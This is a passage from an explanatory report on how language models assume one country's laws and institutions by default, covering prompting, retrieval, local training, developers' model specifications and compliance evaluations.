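The effect depended on the country. Across the eight models, the total distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to adopt French culture, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

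Even where prompting helped, large gaps remained. After prompting for India, the average model was still about 21 points from the published scores on each dimension, compared with 27 before. Those scores are also only one way of describing a culture, and models' survey answers can change with details such as the order of the options.

A bigger limit for questions about institutions is that the survey measures values rather than knowledge of institutions. A model that imitates French attitudes to rules at work hasn't necessarily learned how much notice a French employer must give. Sharing the average attitudes of the user's country may not even be useful. A Japanese employee asking about overtime pay needs to know what Japanese law requires, whatever most people in Japan think about loyalty to an employer.

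A developer who wants the model to apply the correct rules should name the country and, where it matters, the type of contract. For example, "The user has a murabaha contract in Malaysia" gives the model facts it can use, while "Respond as a Malaysian Muslim" prompts it to act out a stereotype and leaves the contract unspecified.

### Local sources and local training

Retrieving a local text, such as a statute or a bank's terms, can correct outdated knowledge and let users check the source, but the system has to search the right country's documents. A search for "late payment rules" that doesn't name a country may return the American page. Web search did not reliably reduce unstated American assumptions in tests by Ceron and colleagues, and supplying the provisions in *CROSSLEX* brought only limited gains.

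The *LUCid* results suggest one reason for this difficulty. A search that looks for similar text will rate English and Australian pages about rental deposits almost equally, because both discuss the same subject. A safer system would work in this order:

1. Decide whether the answer depends on a country or type of contract.
2. Find that detail in the question or the user's settings, or ask for it.
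3. Exclude documents from elsewhere.
4. Search the remaining documents and cite the provision used.

The third step matters most for countries that share a language. It requires labeling each document with its jurisdiction and removing outdated laws, which is expensive for a small country with few digital records.

Training on local material puts local knowledge into the model itself. Luther and Brown say attempts to do this for Sweden and Japan had limited results. They add that training a model from scratch is expensive, and that a developer with users from many cultures might need several models. Further training of an existing model costs less, and it helped small models cite the right laws in *CROSSLEX*. But models trained for Arabic or Taiwan have had mixed results.

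Giving a model more local knowledge doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's different defaults in English and Arabic showed. A developer would need to train the model on when each set of rules applies, and then test it with questions that don't specify which rules to use.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec recommends something close to the calculation above, telling models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. They should first try to find the missing information in the context or a trusted source. They should then attempt an answer and tell the user what information would improve it, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

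The guidance doesn't set a threshold for "too costly", and it weighs harms and inconveniences regardless of who bears them. A model could follow it faithfully and still treat a rare loss to a small group as acceptable because it spares everyone else a question.

Developers and users can also override it easily, even by implication, because OpenAI classes it as a "guideline", the lowest of its five levels of authority. An app that tells the model to "give only one answer", as Wang and Suresh's strictest condition did, could therefore discourage both questions and comparisons, but it could still require the model to name the country in that answer.

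Anthropic takes a similar position. It trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles, and the January 2026 version tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI has a separate policy on adapting its products to particular countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The policy promises to respect local laws and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula. In products such as ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

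This policy mainly protects users from a government that wants its own version of the facts. It doesn't cover how a model should work out which country's rules a user needs. Giving users in Estonia and the United States different answers about notice periods wouldn't change any facts, because they are asking about different laws.

A version of the model made for one country could help. Many people in Estonia speak Russian, and a student there who asks in Russian about employment should get Estonian rules. A national product gives the model a better clue about which country's rules apply than the language does. It would serve exchange students less well if it applied Estonian law to questions about their home countries without saying so.

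### Do models follow the guidance?

OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
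| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models have replaced all of these. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes in the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest-scoring model, so a preference for its own style may have raised its score.

The results provide little evidence about institutional defaults. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three conversations per requirement. Guo and Wolfe describe this as a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each requirement is or how often it matters to users. They also publish no separate score for whether a model asks about a missing country or states the one it assumed.

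The gap between the Spec and the models' behaviour is partly intentional. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of what models currently do. It also acknowledges that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn the right response for the wrong reason. Either problem could produce a model that has learned to ask which "Giants" someone means but not which country's dismissal law applies.

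OpenAI continues to revise the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an August 2026 revision that clarifies how models should respond to false premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The announcement mentions no change to the guidance on clarifying questions.

Outsiders can check whether models follow their developers' specifications because these documents are public. *SpecEval* (2025) does this using other models as judges. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also explain how they make their models follow a specification and report how well they succeed.

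A useful report on institutional defaults would cover questions about law, money and family from many countries, each posed with and without the detail that the answer depends on. It would show how often the model asked for the detail, stated its assumption, or answered without stating it, with separate results for users whom the default doesn't fit. Wang and Suresh's 60 prompts could supply part of the test, but graders would have to record whether each answer said which country it assumed, because the original labels did not.
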